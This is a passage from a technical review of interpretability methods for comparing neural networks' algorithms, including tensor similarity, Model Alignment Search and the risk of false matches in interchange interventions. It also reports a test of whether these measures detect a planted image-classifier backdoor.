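These comparisons are between checkpoints of one network, which share their starting weights. A further test provides some evidence across seeds. The researchers trained another network from a different seed and subtracted the tensor it had before learning 9 from the one it had afterwards. The main network's similarity to this difference fell when they removed 9 and recovered when they put it back.

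In the backdoor test, 10 per cent of the training images carried the black diamond. The network learned to label 96 per cent of such images as 9, and its accuracy on ordinary test images was 81 per cent. For each measure, the table shows the average similarity between checkpoints from the same period (before or after the backdoor) minus the average similarity between checkpoints from different periods.

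| Measure | Drop in similarity |
|---|---|
| Outputs on ordinary images | 0.09 |
| Cosine between raw weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output for 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Comparing outputs on images with the diamond works best, but the tester has to know the trigger. Tensor similarity doesn't require knowing the trigger, but the tester has to look at the right digit to get the figure of 0.43. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues give no corresponding figure for further training on ordinary images alone, so some of the drop may come from the extra training itself.

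A single bilinear layer was trained on modular addition with $p=113$, using 60 per cent of the input pairs. Accuracy on the remaining pairs jumped from chance to perfect, but tensor similarity between checkpoints showed that the network kept changing long afterwards. Its frequencies settled only near the end of training, when the loss also reached its minimum.

A score that tracks algorithms should not respond to that later change if the network runs the clock algorithm throughout. But tensor similarity makes the same grouping error as linear CKA, because two clocks that share $m$ of $K$ equally strong frequencies again score $m/K$. A bilinear layer that reproduced a pizza's logits would score 0.90 against a clock with the same frequencies.

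Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also applied tensor similarity to a small two-layer attention-only language model. It divided training into distinct periods, while four other measures separated only the earliest checkpoints from the rest. One of the four compared logits on random Gaussian inputs, and this measure should agree with tensor similarity for a single layer. Their disagreement here may come from symmetrising each layer separately. Nobody has worked out what changed inside the model between the periods, so we can't tell from this result which measure was right.

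### Same function, different steps

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues present tensor similarity as a test of whether two networks "execute identical internal logic regardless of differences in parametrisation". But their formal definition of equivalence requires only that the two functions be the same up to a positive factor. Functions can agree everywhere while the steps differ, even in a single bilinear layer. For example,

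$$x_1x_2=\tfrac14\big[(x_1+x_2)^2-(x_1-x_2)^2\big].$$

Two layers can compute the same product of two inputs in different ways. One multiplies the inputs directly with one hidden neuron, while the other uses two neurons to square their sum and their difference, then subtracts one square from the other. The layers' symmetrised tensors are identical, so the score is 1, but linear CKA between their hidden activations is 0.71 over Gaussian inputs.

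An intervention shows that the squaring layer and the direct layer differ in their hidden neurons. On the input (1, 1), the squaring layer has hidden values 4 and 0 and outputs 1. On (2, 1), the values are 9 and 1 and the output is 2. Replacing the 4 in the first run with the 9 from the second changes the output to 2.25. The direct layer has only one hidden value, so copying it between runs on the same two inputs can only give an output of 1 or 2. Sun and Toneva require an interpretation of a network to predict the effects of such interventions as well as the output. No description that includes the two squares would meet this requirement for the direct layer.

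In the score's defence, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues want a measure that doesn't depend on whether a computation uses one neuron or several, and both layers multiply two numbers when described coarsely enough. Agreement on every input is also much stricter than agreement on a test set. A shortcut that imitates an algorithm on ordinary data will usually differ from it elsewhere, as the backdoor did. Still, this makes tensor similarity a strong test of function, the loosest of the three definitions of "same algorithm" discussed earlier. The formula for deep networks responds to some internal differences, such as the order in which a network multiplies four inputs, but only because full symmetrisation takes too much computation.

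Testing every input can also cause grouping errors, since some of a network's weights may not affect its outputs on real inputs. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained small networks to find the second-largest of four numbers, drawn from nine distributions. Tensor similarity correlated with the similarity of the networks' outputs on their own input distribution at above 0.9 for eight of the distributions. The correlation was only 0.61 for the ninth, in which the fourth number was always −10, because many of the weights then did not affect the answer.

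The restriction to polynomial networks rules out standard transformers and ReLU networks. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues cite evidence that polynomial versions perform comparably, but comparing existing networks would require retraining them as polynomial networks, and the retrained networks might use different mechanisms.

### Swapping activity between networks

*Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) builds on interchange interventions, which, unlike tensor similarity, work with ordinary networks. It starts from distributed alignment search, a method from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). A variable such as a count may be spread over many neurons, so the method learns a rotation that gathers the variable into a few coordinates, then swaps the values of those coordinates between two runs of the same network.

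Model Alignment Search learns such a map for each of two networks, so that the coordinates are interchangeable between them. If $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the networks' activations and $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are the learned maps, a swap from network 2 into network 1 produces

$$h_1'=Q_1^{-1}\big[(I-D)\,Q_1h_1+D\,Q_2h_2\big],$$

where $D$ keeps the chosen coordinates and sets the others to zero. Network 1 then continues from $h_1'$. Grant allows each map to rotate, reflect and uniformly rescale the activations, which makes it invertible.

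Suppose both networks count objects, and network 1 has been shown five while network 2 has been shown three. Swapping network 2's count into network 1 should make network 1 behave as if it had been shown three. Training adjusts the maps, but not the networks, to produce this behaviour. It uses swaps in both directions between the networks, as well as swaps within each network, which discourage the maps from including activity that doesn't affect behaviour. The score is the accuracy on new swaps in the direction where accuracy is lowest.

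A successful swap is evidence that both networks hold the same information at that point, in formats that a simple map can convert, and that each can use the other's version. It doesn't show how either network computed the information. One network might count objects one at a time and another in pairs, and swapping their counts could still succeed.

### Networks that count

Grant's main task shows a network between 1 and 20 objects, followed by a signal to respond. The network must then produce one response for each object and stop. Grant trained GRUs and two-layer transformers on this task until they were more than 99.99 per cent accurate.

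Earlier analyses had found that the GRU solves the task by keeping a running count in its state, while the transformer recalculates what it needs from the earlier tokens at every step. Model Alignment Search gave a low score when it compared their hidden states, as it should if those analyses are right. CKA and RSA gave fairly high scores, which suggests that they failed to distinguish the two mechanisms.

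However, the score is low because the swap changes the transformer's activations at only one position. This has little effect on later answers, which the transformer computes from earlier tokens. Two transformers that both recount would probably also get a low score, which would be a grouping error. Grant describes a version that swaps activations at every position up to a chosen point, which could avoid this.

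Model Alignment Search gave high scores for both the hidden states and the input embeddings when comparing GRUs that differed only in their seeds. RSA gave a low score for the embeddings. This may reflect a poor choice of correlation measure more than a failure of RSA, because replacing rank correlation with Pearson correlation brought the values close to their maximum.

Grant also compared Model Alignment Search with model stitching, which learns a map from one network's activations into another and checks whether the combined network still works. For $n$ networks, stitching in every direction takes $n(n-1)$ maps, while Model Alignment Search takes only $n$. Stitching was nearly perfect even when the map could pass on only two dimensions, whereas Model Alignment Search needed about four. Stitching is easier because it replaces all of the receiving network's activations, so it needs only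 one workable state for each response. It can also rely on information that the source network holds but does not use. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) reports a related problem, in which a stitched network uses cues that neither original network had learned to use.

Other experiments tested whether networks represent numbers in the same way. Some GRUs were trained to give a count's remainder after division by 4, and others to round the count to the nearest multiple of 3. Distributed alignment search could swap a single count variable successfully within each network, but swaps between networks trained on different tasks were less accurate. The networks therefore had a count in common but encoded it differently. The lower accuracy is a failure to group them only if the label leaves out the encoding.

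In a comparison with GRUs that did arithmetic, the count of objects was more interchangeable with the number of operations left to perform than with the running total. The number of operations left ranged from 1 to 10, while the total could reach 20. Restricting the total to 1 to 10 raised its swap accuracy considerably, but accuracy was still higher for the operations left, so the difference in range explains only part of the result.

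Grant's test on language models has weaker labels. It compared copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on toxic or non-toxic text. Toxic copies were more interchangeable with one another than with non-toxic ones, but non-toxic copies showed no significant difference. The labels describe the training data, and nobody had established that the two groups used different mechanisms.

### When a map finds a false match

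Which maps a score permits affects both kinds of error. Suppose two clocks each have one circle, with frequencies 3 and 17 and $p=59$. The answer 14 is at the same angle on the first circle as 58 is on the second, so if the first network's answer is 14, copying its output circle into the second network would make the second answer 58. Rotating the circle before copying it can correct this for about one answer in 59. Model Alignment Search would therefore fail to group the clocks. A map that could rearrange points on the circle would group them, but it might also succeed between networks that have nothing in common.

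Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can pass interchange interventions for any algorithm if the map between them is unrestricted. In their experiments, flexible maps reached 100 per cent swap accuracy on indirect-object identification in language models with random weights. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough for perfect accuracy. Swap accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how complex the map was and how well the same kind of map does on an untrained network.

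Restricting the map to rotations reduces the risk but does not remove it. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with an extra neuron that records the gender of a sentence's subject but has no outgoing connections. Another direction in the same layer controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A map can combine the neuron with this direction, so that swapping "gender" changes the verb.

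For example, suppose the gender neuron is 3 for "woman" and −3 for "man", and the model uses a plural verb when the value in its number direction is above 0. Both subjects are singular, so both have a number value of −1. Rotating the two directions by 45 degrees gives a coordinate proportional to the sum of the two values, which is 2 for "woman" and −4 for "man". Copying this coordinate from the "woman" sentence into the "man" sentence raises the sum by 6, shared equally between the two directions. The number value rises from −1 to 2, and the verb changes from "is" to "are". The reverse swap lowers the number value to −4, and the verb stays singular. A tester might wrongly conclude that the model uses gender to choose the verb.

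Sutter and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can create such a match whenever one direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and another controls the output. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions. Even a unique match can be false, so this problem differs from the one Méloux and colleagues found, where several algorithms fit one network.

A more realistic case is carrying the one in addition. In 27 + 64, the ones digits add to more than 9, so the tens digit increases by one. Copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into this problem should change the answer from 91 to 81. In Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, rotations could not produce this change reliably, but rotating the activations and then applying an unrestricted linear map to just two coordinates could.

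Sutter and colleagues then removed those two dimensions from the model. Its accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, so the model barely depended on them. Because models can sometimes compensate for missing activity, this is strong but not conclusive evidence of a false match. The researchers could also use the same carry information to change answers by amounts other than 10, which carrying a one would never do.

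Model Alignment Search's swaps within each network don't protect against this, because a false match can pass them too. Checking that the swapped activations resemble natural ones offers some protection. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that common interventions often produce activations outside a network's usual range. For example, if the natural states fill a disc of radius 1, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc. Some of these departures are harmless because later layers ignore them, but others can activate pathways that the network doesn't normally use.

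Grant and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a training penalty that pulls swapped activations towards recorded states with the intended values. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, the penalty brought activations closer to their natural range without changing swap accuracy. It would not exclude every false match, since a swap can also move activations to a state that the network normally reaches from other inputs.

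Networks with planted mechanisms could show how often false matches occur. In the earlier XOR example, one algorithm computes "$a$ and $b$", while the other computes "$a$ but not $b$" and "$b$ but not $a$". A layer that contains only the second algorithm's two variables has the same state for (0, 0) and (1, 1). No map, however flexible, could pass every swap for "$a$ and $b$" together with "$a$ or $b$", because some swaps require different outputs from those two inputs. Adding unused copies of $a$ and $b$ to the layer would leave the algorithm unchanged but make a false match possible. Repeating the search with increasingly flexible maps would show how flexible a map must be before false matches appear.
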